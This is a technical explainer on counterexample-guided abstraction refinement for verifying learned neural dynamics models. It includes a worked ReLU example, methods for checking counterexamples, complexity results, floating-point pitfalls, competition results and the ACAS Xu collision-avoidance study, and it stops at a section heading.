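# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for learned dynamics models

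## What is the refinement loop, and what does it do to a learned dynamics model?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, is a method for proving that a system never enters a bad state. It replaces the system with a much smaller finite model, checks that model exhaustively, and adds detail only where the simplification has caused a false alarm. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Somesh Jha, Yuan Lu and Helmut Veith introduced it in 2000 to check hardware designs, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, and published a longer journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, in 2003. Other researchers extended it to software, to hybrid systems (machines whose continuous motion switches between discrete modes) and, more recently, to systems containing neural networks.

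A learned dynamics model is a neural network f that maps the current state of a system, and an action if the system is controlled, to the next state or to a probability distribution over next states. Engineers train one from data when they lack good equations, and a planner or controller then relies on its predictions. It is easy to run the network from any starting state, but even a million test runs leave the states in between unchecked. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) aims to establish a property of all the states at once. Each round changes the finite model that stands in for the network and leaves the network's weights as they are.

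### States, transitions and safety

A state is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart, that determines what the system does next. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as a transition system, which consists of a set X of states, a subset X₀ of initial states, and a function f from X to X. A run starts at some x₀ in X₀ and continues with x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on without end.

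In a learned dynamics model, the network is f. If the network also takes an action as input, one can either fix a policy π, so that the next state is f(x, π(x)), or allow every action, so that a state can have several successors. If the network outputs a distribution over next states, the transitions need probabilities, and "unsafe" means that the probability of reaching a bad state is too high.

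A system satisfies a safety property if it never enters a given set of unsafe states. In the running example of Peper and colleagues, a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading must stay at least 5 units away from an obstacle. This is a safety property because coming too close even once violates it permanently. The vehicle must also come within 8 units of a goal at some point, which is a liveness property because the vehicle might still reach the goal no matter how long it has taken so far.

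A model checker is a program that uses exhaustive search to determine whether such properties hold in a finite transition system. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic light as a toy example. Each state pairs the colour of the light with what a car is doing, and the unsafe state is a red light with the car driving. Starting from a red light with the car stopped, the search finds only four other states. The unsafe state is not among these five, so the property holds. If the search had reached it, the checker would have returned the path there as a counterexample.

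This only works when there are few enough states to enumerate. A digital circuit has finitely many states, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the circuit's description, which makes plain search impractical. A network over real numbers has infinitely many states, so a search cannot enumerate them all.

### Cells, and why a proof carries over

The remedy is to group states into cells, or abstract states, each of which is a set of states that the finite model treats as one. The cells often come from a grid. Peper and colleagues, for example, cut each of their vehicle's three coordinates into 10 intervals, which makes 1,000 cells. Cells can also come from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "x + y is at most 1". Two states share a cell when every predicate has the same answer for both, so k predicates give up to 2^k cells (Rümmer, *Craig Interpolation in Program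 Verification*, 2025). The finite model whose states are the cells is the abstraction, and the system it represents is the concrete model.

Everything then depends on which transitions the abstraction has. Write f(c) for the image of a cell c, meaning the set of all f(x) with x in c, and Post(c) for the cells to which the abstraction has a transition from c. The abstraction is sound if the cells cover all the states, if every cell that contains an initial state counts as initial, and if for every cell c

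f(c) ⊆ ⋃ Post(c).

The image of each cell must lie within the union of its abstract successors. A cell also must not mix safe and unsafe states, unless the checker treats the whole cell as unsafe.

Under these conditions, a safety proof on the abstraction also applies to the concrete model. Take any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the model. Its first state lies in an initial cell. If xₖ lies in some cell c, then the next state f(xₖ) lies in f(c), and hence in one of the cells in Post(c). By induction, every run follows a path through the abstraction. So if no abstract path reaches an unsafe cell, no run reaches an unsafe state.

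The induction does not work backwards, because the abstraction has a transition from c to c′ as soon as one state of c leads into c′. A path through three cells may therefore use one state of the middle cell to arrive and a different one to leave. An abstract counterexample is a path through cells from an initial one to an unsafe one, and it shows only that the concrete model may be unsafe. It is feasible if some run of the concrete model follows it, and spurious otherwise. As Baldan and colleagues put it, a sound abstraction exposes every real counterexample but may also produce false alarms.

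Merging just two states can produce a false counterexample. Clarke and colleagues describe a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and merge green and yellow into a single cell, "go". Because green leads to yellow, the abstraction has a transition from go to itself. It therefore allows an endless path on which the light never turns red again, although the real light always returns to red.

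A second source of false alarms, which matters a good deal with networks, is overestimating f(c). Computing f(c) exactly can take a lot of computation, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape. The simplest method in the tutorial by Peper and colleagues draws the smallest upright box around the image and makes every cell that touches the box a successor. This keeps the abstraction sound but can add transitions that no state takes. Pushing intervals through a network one operation at a time can also overestimate the output. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, always outputs exactly 1 for x between 1 and 3, but interval arithmetic gives [1, 3] − [0, 2] = [−1, 3]. A path can therefore be spurious because no state takes one of its transitions, or because each transition is possible but no state can follow them all in sequence, and smaller cells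 help in both cases.

Because a network takes little compute to run, one can estimate the transitions by sampling instead of computing enclosures. The result is a statistical claim about safety rather than a proof, since a single missing transition is enough to break the induction. In an example from Peper and colleagues, 12 transitions appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 random states. A statistical bound then gives 95 per cent confidence that the transitions still missing carry less than a tenth of the total probability. For a system that can only be observed from outside, such an estimate may be the best available.

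### The loop and its exits

With these pieces in hand the algorithm is short.

1. Divide the states into cells and compute a sound set of successors for each cell.
2. Model-check the abstraction. If no path leads from an initial cell to an unsafe one, stop: the concrete model is safe.
3. Otherwise take the path that the checker returns and test whether any run of the concrete model follows it. If one does, stop: the concrete model is unsafe, and that run shows how.
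4. If none does, split a cell on the path so that the path disappears, recompute the transitions that the split affects, and go back to step 2.

Practical versions have another exit, a cap on the number of refinements, after which the answer is simply "unknown".

Step 3 follows whole sets of states. Let the path be c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Start with S₁, the initial states in c₁, and compute

Sᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ cᵢ

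for each further cell. Sᵢ contains exactly the states of cᵢ at which a run can arrive after keeping to the path so far. Clarke and colleagues proved that the path is feasible precisely when none of these sets is empty. If Sᵢ is the first empty one, then cᵢ₋₁ is the failure cell: runs do get there, but the states that they reach are not the ones that lead on. For circuits, standard symbolic methods compute the sets. For a network the computation is a verification problem of its own, one for which researchers often turn to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can hold together.

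The paper from 2000 has an example with 12 numbered states in four cells of three, where the checker returns a path through all four cells. States 1, 2 and 3 are initial and lead to 4, 5 and 6. From there, runs reach only state 9 in the third cell, and 9 has no transition into the fourth. The abstract transition into the fourth cell exists because of state 7, which no run reaches. The third cell therefore has to be split so that 7 and 9 are in different cells. State 8 can go with either, because no run reaches it and it has no transition into the fourth cell.

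A spurious counterexample shows where the abstraction is too coarse. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (2025) formalizes this by treating the loop as two alternating searches. The first fixes the predicates and searches for a path to an unsafe state, and the second fixes that path and searches for predicates that rule it out. If the first search finds a path, the current predicates are insufficient to prove safety, but the system may still be safe.

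Some work before 2000 had already used false alarms to refine a model. Clarke and colleagues credit Kurshan's 1994 "localization reduction", which starts with the few components of a design closest to the property, lets all other variables take arbitrary values, and adds more of those variables when a counterexample proves spurious. That method includes each variable either fully or not at all. Splitting cells can include a variable partially, so each refinement can be small and the finite model grows slowly.

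In its first tests, the prototype found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor, a design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) that two leading model checkers of the day had failed to verify. It abstracted 144 variables and needed three refinements. On smaller public designs, the gains varied. The new method took less than a quarter of the conventional checker's time on ten properties of a PCI bus, but nearly the same time on the easiest designs.

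Clarke and colleagues could also guarantee that the loop ends. Each split makes cells smaller, and every cell must contain at least one state, so a finite system allows only finitely many splits. Cells of real-valued states can be split indefinitely, so the guarantee as it stands does not extend to a learned dynamics model.

### One refinement from start to finish

A network with two ReLU units and a one-dimensional state is enough to see every step:

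f(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) + 0.9.

For x between 0 and 2, only the first unit is active and f(x) = 0.5x + 0.9. Above 2, both units are active and f(x) = 1.5x − 1.1. The system starts somewhere in [0, 1], and any state above 3 is unsafe. The coarsest sensible division has three cells: the initial cell A = [0, 1], B = (1, 3], and C, which contains everything above 3. Because f never decreases, a cell's image runs from f at its lower end to f at its upper end, so no enclosure is necessary.

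| Cell | Image under f | Abstract successors |
|---|---|---|
| A = [0, 1] | [0.9, 1.4] | A, B |
| B = (1, 3] | (1.4, 3.4] | B, C |
| C = above 3 | above 3.4 | C |

The model checker looks for a way from A to C and returns the path A, B, C.

The replay starts with S₁, which is all of A. The image of S₁ is [0.9, 1.4], and the part of that in B is S₂ = (1, 1.4]. The image of S₂ is (1.4, 1.6], which contains nothing above 3, so S₃ is empty. The path is therefore spurious, and B is the failure cell. Both transitions on the path are genuine, but no state in A can follow them in sequence. Running the network from a single starting state would not have established this. The run from x = 1 goes 1, 1.4, 1.6, which rules out only that state, whereas the set calculation covers all of A.

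The states of B that lead to C are those with 1.5x − 1.1 > 3, that is, x above 2.733. The failure cell B therefore has three parts: (1, 1.4], where runs arrive; (2.733, 3], from which runs reach C in one step; and the states in between, which play no role on this path. A split has to separate the two outer parts. Cutting halfway between 1.4 and 2.733, at 2.067, gives B₁ = (1, 2.067] and B₂ = (2.067, 3]. This is equivalent to adding the predicate "x is greater than 2.067".

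The image of A still lies within A and B₁. The image of B₁ runs from 1.4 to f(2.067) = 2.0, which is inside B₁. B₂ has transitions to B₁, to itself and to C, but neither A nor B₁ has a transition to B₂. On the second pass the checker therefore finds that only A and B₁ are reachable, so C is unreachable. One refinement was enough to prove that no run from [0, 1] ever exceeds 3.

So little refinement was needed because the network has two resting points, at 1.8 and 2.2, and the new boundary falls between them. Runs that start below 2.2 settle towards 1.8, and runs that start above it climb until they pass 3. The original B contained starting points of both kinds. The placement of the cut was partly luck. A cut at 1.5 would also have removed the path A, B, C, but it would have left another spurious path through both halves of B, so the choice of cut affects how many rounds follow.

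### Three kinds of system

Published work applies all or part of the loop to three kinds of system. These systems differ in what is learned from data and in what a counterexample is replayed on.

| System | Learned part | Where one replays a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Network as the whole dynamics (recurrent networks, learned transition models) | The map from state to next state | On the network |
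| Known dynamics with a neural policy | The choice of action | On the equations and the policy together |
| Model learned from logged traces | The transitions of a finite or probabilistic model | On the recorded runs, or on the system that produced them |

The worked example belongs in the top row, the case that "learned dynamics model" properly describes. It is also the least studied case, with few published studies running the complete loop around a learned transition model. Much of the work that looks similar addresses a related but different problem. *Neural Abstractions* (2023), for example, reverses the roles. The concrete model is a known set of equations, the abstraction is a network trained on samples of them, and an SMT solver certifies an upper bound on the network's error over the whole domain.

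*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) comes closer because it does split regions. It aims to certify that a network N stays within a distance ε of known dynamics f. On each region, the method replaces f with a linear approximation that has error bounds, then searches for a point where N might be more than ε from f. This counterexample is a single point rather than a path, so computing the true distance between N and f there is enough to check it. If the distance is at most ε, the counterexample came from the linearization error, and the method splits the region in two. If the distance is larger, the counterexample is genuine.

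Certificates of this sort would complement the loop. In the worked example, the network maps no state in A or B₁ above 2.0, and B₁ extends to 2.067. If a certificate showed that the network's error never exceeds 0.06, the same two cells would also enclose the true dynamics. Without a certificate, the proof applies only to the network.

When a neural policy controls a system with known dynamics, only the choice of action is learned. The network complicates the computation of Post(c), because different states in one cell may receive different actions. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) avoids this by training the policy on cells. The network takes a cell as input and returns one action for all of it, and the verifier then computes intervals that cover everywhere that action can lead. More commonly, methods analyze a policy that has already been trained. *A Review of Validation and Verification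 of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes one such method, published by Vinzent and colleagues in 2022. It builds a predicate abstraction of only the moves the policy would make, and it outperformed an abstraction that ignored the policy. It needs full access to the network and a formal model of the decision problem. In that version, the user also had to supply the predicates by hand, so there was no automatic refinement.

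*S^3* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstraction without waiting for counterexamples. It keeps the number of cells fixed and moves their boundaries by gradient descent to reduce false transitions, while its method of computing successors keeps the abstraction sound. It assumes that the closed-loop dynamics are known and twice differentiable, but a ReLU policy breaks the differentiability assumption wherever one of its units switches on or off.

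Some systems fit partly in more than one row. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) considers a controller that acts on camera images, with a learned surrogate that supplies the image for each state. Most of the looseness in the bounds comes from the surrogate. A wide cell produces a wide range of possible images, which loosens the bounds on the action, and the error accumulates over the steps of a run. Refinement splits cells here too, to narrow the range of images that reaches the controller. The system is closest to the neural-policy row, although its difficulty lies in the surrogate, a second learned component.

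When only logged traces are available, with no equations and possibly no neural network, an algorithm uses them to estimate a finite model, often a Markov model, whose transitions carry probabilities. Splitting a state also divides its data, so each half is estimated from fewer observations. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) found that refinement with splitting was only marginally better on average than refinement without it. The paper leaves open under what conditions refinement is worthwhile.

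## How can one tell whether an abstract counterexample is real in the neural model?

Step 3 of the loop checks whether any run of the concrete model follows the path that the model checker returned. When the model contains a neural network, there are three ways to do this. Running the network from one starting state takes the least computation. Pushing a whole set of states through the network takes more, and translating the network into constraints and having a solver search for a run takes the most.

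If the check is undecided, the loop can still split a cell. The split may be wasted effort, but it cannot cause a wrong verdict, because the abstraction stays sound and "unsafe" still requires an actual run.

### Running the network from one state

One can test an abstract counterexample by choosing an initial state in the first cell of its path and applying the network once for each step. If the run reaches an unsafe state, the concrete model is unsafe, even if the run left the cells on the path. If the run stays safe, it does not refute the counterexample, because it tests only one of infinitely many initial states.

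Projected gradient descent can search for a starting state instead of picking one at random. Because a network is differentiable almost everywhere, one can calculate which small change to the input moves the output towards the unsafe set, make that change, and repeat, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that try such a search or plain sampling before they attempt a proof. One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, was designed to include counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety.

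A solver can also propose the starting state. The 2022 method mentioned in the first section, for known dynamics with a neural policy, required the user to supply the predicates. Its 2023 successor, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, automates the refinement. To check a path, the tool first uses an SMT solver to find a sequence of states that fits the path's moves, ignoring the policy. This query takes little compute because it leaves out the network. The tool then runs the policy on each state in the sequence. The counterexample is real if the policy chooses the required action every time. Otherwise, the tool treats the path as spurious and refines the abstraction, although a different sequence along the same path might have succeeded.

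Vinzent and colleagues proved that their loop still reaches a correct verdict. Their state variables are bounded integers, so there are finitely many states, and each refinement separates at least two states that shared a cell. The argument does not apply to real-valued states.

### Pushing a set of states along the path

To refute a path, one has to cover every starting state at once. The replay in the first section did this with the sets Sᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ cᵢ. If the exact image is too expensive to compute, an enclosure of it will do. Start with T₁, which contains S₁, and let

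Tᵢ = F(Tᵢ₋₁) ∩ cᵢ,

where F(T) is any set that contains f(T). Each Tᵢ then contains Sᵢ. If some Tᵢ is empty, so is Sᵢ, and the path is spurious. If none is empty, the answer is "unknown", because the states that survive may exist only in the enclosure.

For the path A, B, C of the worked example, interval arithmetic reproduces the exact images and so refutes the path. But this success depends on how the network happens to compute f. Suppose that training had produced a network with an extra unit:

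f(x) = 2.5 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) + 0.9.

This is the same function, since 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. But interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and ignores that the first two depend on the same x, so it now maps [0, 1] to [−1.1, 3.4]. The first step no longer rules out any of B, and the enclosure of the second step is [−2.6, 7.4], which extends well into C. The answer has changed from "spurious" to "unknown", although every run is the same as before.

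One remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and run each piece through the model separately. In this example, splitting [0, 1] into four pieces still gives "unknown" for three of them. With eight pieces, none reaches C, which refutes the path. The split is used only for this check and doesn't change the abstraction's cells.

The other remedy is a better enclosure. Modern verifiers bound each unit by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers, so that 2.5x and −2x cancel as they should. A ReLU is exactly linear if its input z keeps one sign over the whole set. If z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit is undecided, and a verifier can enclose its output y with three inequalities:

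y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The linear constraints for an undecided unit describe a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. Each undecided unit adds some slack, which later layers and steps can magnify. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The competition results give a rough measure of how many problems the two quick checks can settle. A deliberately minimal entry, SuperSimple, runs projected gradient descent, then linear bounds, and then stops. On the main track of 3,373 problems, it found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds a systematic search over cases and found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many violations but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple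 ran without a graphics processor, 14 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the designers of some benchmarks had removed problems that simple bounds could prove. Still, it suggests that real counterexamples often take little computation to confirm and that most of the computation goes into refuting false ones.

### Deciding the question with constraints

The exact check treats the states on the path as unknowns and asks a solver whether any values satisfy all the conditions. Cells bounded by linear inequalities are easy to write down, as are the network's weighted sums. Only the ReLU needs a device, because it is linear on either side of zero but not across it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the standard one. For a unit with input z and output y = ReLU(z), add a variable s for the amount by which z falls below zero and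 a binary variable b for the side that z is on:

z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − b), s ≤ M⁻b, b ∈ {0, 1}.

M⁺ and M⁻ are constants large enough that z always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If b = 0, then s must be 0 and y = z, so the unit is active. If b = 1, then y must be 0 and z = −s, so the unit is off. Such constants are guaranteed to exist only if the network's inputs are bounded, as they are in a bounded cell but not in a cell such as "everything above 3".

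In the worked example, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the states in A, B and C. Two units over two steps would need four binary variables, but the cells settle three of them. For x₁ between 0 and 1, the first unit is active and the second, whose input is x₁ − 2, is off. For x₂ between 1 and 3, the first unit is active again. Only the second unit in the second step is undecided, with an input between −1 and 1, so M⁺ = M⁻ = 1. The whole path becomes

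0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.9, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3,

x₂ − 2 = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 − b, s ≤ b, b ∈ {0, 1},

x₃ = 0.5x₂ + y + 0.9, x₃ ≥ 3.

(The cells here include their boundaries, which mixed-integer solvers require. This makes them slightly larger, so it cannot hide a run.)

With b = 0, the constraints force x₂ to be at least 2, but x₂ is at most 1.4. With b = 1, y is 0 and x₃ is at most 1.6. Neither value of b satisfies the constraints, so the path is spurious. If there had been a solution, its x₁ would have been a starting state from which one could run the network.

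A mixed-integer solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The constraints then imply y ≤ (x₂ − 1)/2, the top edge of the triangle from the previous check, and hence x₃ ≤ x₂ + 0.4 ≤ 1.8. Since this is below 3, the solver doesn't have to try b = 0 and b = 1 separately. It fixes b to one of those values only when the linear program leaves the question open. An SMT solver states each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases and uses the contradictions it finds to skip combinations that would fail for the same reason. Many competition tools do their own case-splitting and bound each case on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, for instance, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

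### Why the exact check becomes expensive

A network with N ReLUs, unrolled along a path of n cells, needs up to N(n − 1) binary variables, which have up to 2^(N(n − 1)) possible combinations. The worked example has 16 combinations. A small control network with 300 ReLUs, followed for ten steps, needs up to 3,000 binary variables and so has up to 2^3,000 combinations.

The cells reduce this growth. Each intermediate state has to lie in a known cell, so the bounds on the units can be recomputed from that cell at every step. In a check of all runs of the same length, they would widen instead. Smaller cells also leave fewer units undecided. In the 2022 work on neural policies, coarse predicates made the solver calls slow for this reason, while very fine ones produced too many cells. The method ran fastest with predicates between these extremes.

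No known method avoids the exponential worst case. Sälzer and Lange study the decision problem behind these checks, which is whether a network with piecewise linear units has an input that satisfies given linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies others. This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because, once one guesses which linear piece each unit uses, what remains is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because a network can encode 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part logical conditions.

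Katz and colleagues had announced the result in 2017, but their proof had gaps in both directions. They proposed guessing the input without showing that a suitable input can be written in reasonable space, and their encoding of 3SAT allowed real-valued solutions that matched no true-or-false assignment. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one zero and one positive).

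A path check is an instance of the same problem, since extra connections can carry each intermediate state to the output, where linear inequalities test whether it lies in its cell. Even one step can therefore be hard to check. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, and an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies that number as the source of the hardness. Unrolling a path multiplies the number of ReLUs by the number of steps.

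Vinzent and colleagues avoid the unrolled query for this reason, and each solver call in their refinement loop involves at most one copy of the policy network. For comparison, they translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran several of its methods, including bounded model checking, which adds a copy of the network for every step. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had 12 hours. On these benchmarks, unrolling the network was a reasonable way to find short counterexamples but a poor way to prove safety. Six of the 27 policies were unsafe, through paths of one to four steps. On three of the six, a nuXmv method was faster than the refinement loop. For the four-step path, nuXmv's best method took 811 seconds and the loop took 8,039. The loop also proved 14 policies safe, while nuXmv proved none safe. No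 method settled the other seven.

### What rounding does to an exact answer

The encoding describes a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. The solver usually rounds too. Even an answer that is exact for the encoding can be wrong about the deployed network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search method that finds such failures in verifiers described as complete, meaning that they should always be able to decide whether a property holds.

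Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors bounds the network's output in exact real arithmetic, not the output the deployed program computes. They built networks whose behavior changes with features of the deployment environment, such as the precision and order of the operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result is little evidence of how often verified networks fail, but it shows that a verifier's guarantee does not necessarily cover the deployed program.

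Rounding can matter over many steps even without an adversary. In the worked example, a run that starts at exactly 2.2 stays there, because f(2.2) = 2.2. Just above 2.2, the network multiplies any deviation by 1.5 at each step, so an upward rounding error of one ten-millionth would grow to 0.8 in about 40 steps and carry the run past 3. Rounding could not push the replay of A, B, C into the unsafe region, because that replay ends 1.4 below the region after only two steps.

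It is sensible to decide first which program on which hardware counts as the concrete model. One can then run that program to confirm counterexamples, and accept a refutation only if its margin exceeds the possible rounding error. The 2026 competition adopted a similar rule. The organizers run each submitted input on a fixed version of the network software. If the output violates the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the chosen software.

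Ordinary bugs in verifiers add to the uncertainty. On the main track, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

### How large a network, and how many steps?

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 per cent).

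The parameter counts overstate what the tools can do, however, because the largest networks classify images and the properties usually concern small changes to a single picture. A cell in a state space can be far larger relative to the range of the inputs. The cersyve benchmark is more informative about dynamics. Its problems cover an entire bounded state space with two to six dimensions, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and each combines the system's dynamics, the control policy and a safety certificate. LSNC-ReLU is the benchmark closest to a learned dynamics model. It combines a neural controller with a small ReLU network that approximates the motion of a drone in a vertical plane, and together they have only 275 parameters. The task is to prove that the controller stabilizes the learned model of the drone. The benchmark's 80 problems have an average time limit of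 27 seconds.

A fairly small network can have many undecided units. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, yet α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

The competition provides much less evidence about long paths, because its standard problem applies a network only once. Until 2026, the common file format could not express a property involving several applications of the same network, so anyone who wanted to check several steps had to merge them into one larger network. The new version can express such properties, which should make path checks easier to compare. For now, competition scores cannot be converted into a number of steps for a learned dynamics model. The four-step path in the 2023 policy experiments is a concrete but older data point, from a network with 32 hidden neurons. Much longer counterexamples are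 possible without encoding the network.

### A replay study: collisions between aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found counterexamples of up to 159 steps in this way. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed its large table of precomputed turn advisories into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLUs. These networks have become a standard test for verifiers, but most studies check one network's output at one moment. Bak and Tran studied whether the aircraft avoid each other, using known dynamics and a neural policy.

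Once a second, the system chooses one of the networks based on its previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The network's inputs are the distance and relative direction of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, and both speeds. The output is "clear of conflict" or an advisory to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Bak and Tran generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the protected aircraft (the "ownship") follows advisories instantly, both speeds are constant, and the intruder flies straight. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. The run is unsafe if there is a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left. The analysis checks for this once a second.

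Bak and Tran round the state before the network receives it. They divide positions, speeds and headings into small ranges, or quanta, and give the network one representative point for each combination. The aircraft still move continuously, but rounding turns the controller into a large lookup table, so they need to run the network only once for each combination of quanta, whatever the network's size or architecture.

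The search runs backwards from the collisions, treating each partition of the unsafe states separately. For a given advisory, the motion over one second is an invertible linear map, so the program can compute the set of states one second earlier. It lists the quanta that this set touches and runs the network on each one for all five possible previous advisories. It keeps only the quanta where the network issues the advisory in question, then repeats the step from those. If the search reaches a quantum beyond 60,760 feet, the quantized system has a path from a permitted start to a collision. If every branch runs out of predecessors, that partition is safe.

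A path in the quantized system may be an artefact of the rounding, so the program replays it in the original system, without rounding, from a point near the middle of the set of starting states. If this witness run ends in a collision, the original system is unsafe. If not, the program halves the quantum for position, speed or heading, in rotation, and searches again. As with any point replay, a safe witness run does not show that the other starting states in the set are safe.

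#### What the search found

The first attempt covered all permitted speeds, with quanta of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. The unsafe region is covered by 4 position squares, 11 ranges for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's and 240 headings. With five previous advisories, and with the aircraft either level or closing vertically, this makes 1,267,200 partitions. The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the counterexamples also ended in collisions when replayed on the original system.

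In one of them, a slow ownship receives a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. In a more troubling one, the ownship has already cleared the intruder's path when a turn advisory brings it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

Many failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer quanta for position and speed. The search then proved the quantized system safe, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. With the ownship between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the quantized system was unsafe again. After they halved the quanta further, a witness run produced a real collision, with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second and the aircraft 498.5 feet apart,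 1.5 feet inside the limit.

Bak and Tran tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the same cases by running 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft in level flight, and another 100 batches with the vertical gap closing.

| | Level flight | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
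| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Simulation would have shown that the system is unsafe, at least in level flight, where roughly one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision. But it would have missed the danger from slower intruders. No simulated collision in level flight involved an intruder slower than 927.6 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 390.1. In that 159-second run, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the collision.

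#### Why this is not a sound abstraction

A proof about the quantized system does not apply to the original one. The network may advise "left" at the representative point and "right" elsewhere in the same quantum, but the search considers only "left". A sound abstraction would need transitions for both. In the notation of the first section, f(c) need not lie within the union of Post(c). The 32-minute proof therefore does not establish whether the original networks are safe above 1,000 feet per second. It would apply directly if the aircraft's controller included the rounding step, which Bak and Tran think could appeal to certifiers.

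An earlier study by Julian and Kochenderfer built a discrete abstraction of a simpler collision avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, and needed 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran analyzed their larger networks at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the earlier abstraction accounted for every state in a cell, while Bak and Tran's method tests the network at one point per quantum.

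Bak and Tran prove that their refinement is complete in a limited sense: if one keeps halving the quanta, eventually either the quantized system is proved safe or a witness run ends in a real collision. The main case is a "robustly unsafe" system, in which all the states in some small ball of initial states receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each advisory moves the states by an invertible linear map, so the whole sequence does too, and the ball arrives in the unsafe region as an ellipsoid with positive volume. Once the quanta are small enough, some partition of the unsafe region fits inside this ellipsoid. Tracing that partition back through the same advisories leads into the original ball, where every witness is a real counterexample.

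If the collisions do not fill such a ball, the proof relies instead on the finite precision of the computer's numbers, because the halving has to stop when the quanta reach that precision. Bak and Tran call this case less practical. The theorem also does not guarantee that the method will find every collision, because a coarse quantized system may be proved safe on the first attempt, which ends the search even if the original system is unsafe.

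The proof does not extend directly to a learned dynamics model, because a ReLU network need not be invertible. The network in the worked example maps every state below 0 to 0.9, so a ball of initial states can shrink to a single point, and no partition of positive size fits inside a point. Searching backwards is also harder because, without a single inverse map, the states that lead into a given set can form a separate piece for each combination of active and inactive units. The number of pieces to search can therefore be exponential, which rounding had avoided.

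## Where should a cell be cut after a spurious counterexample?

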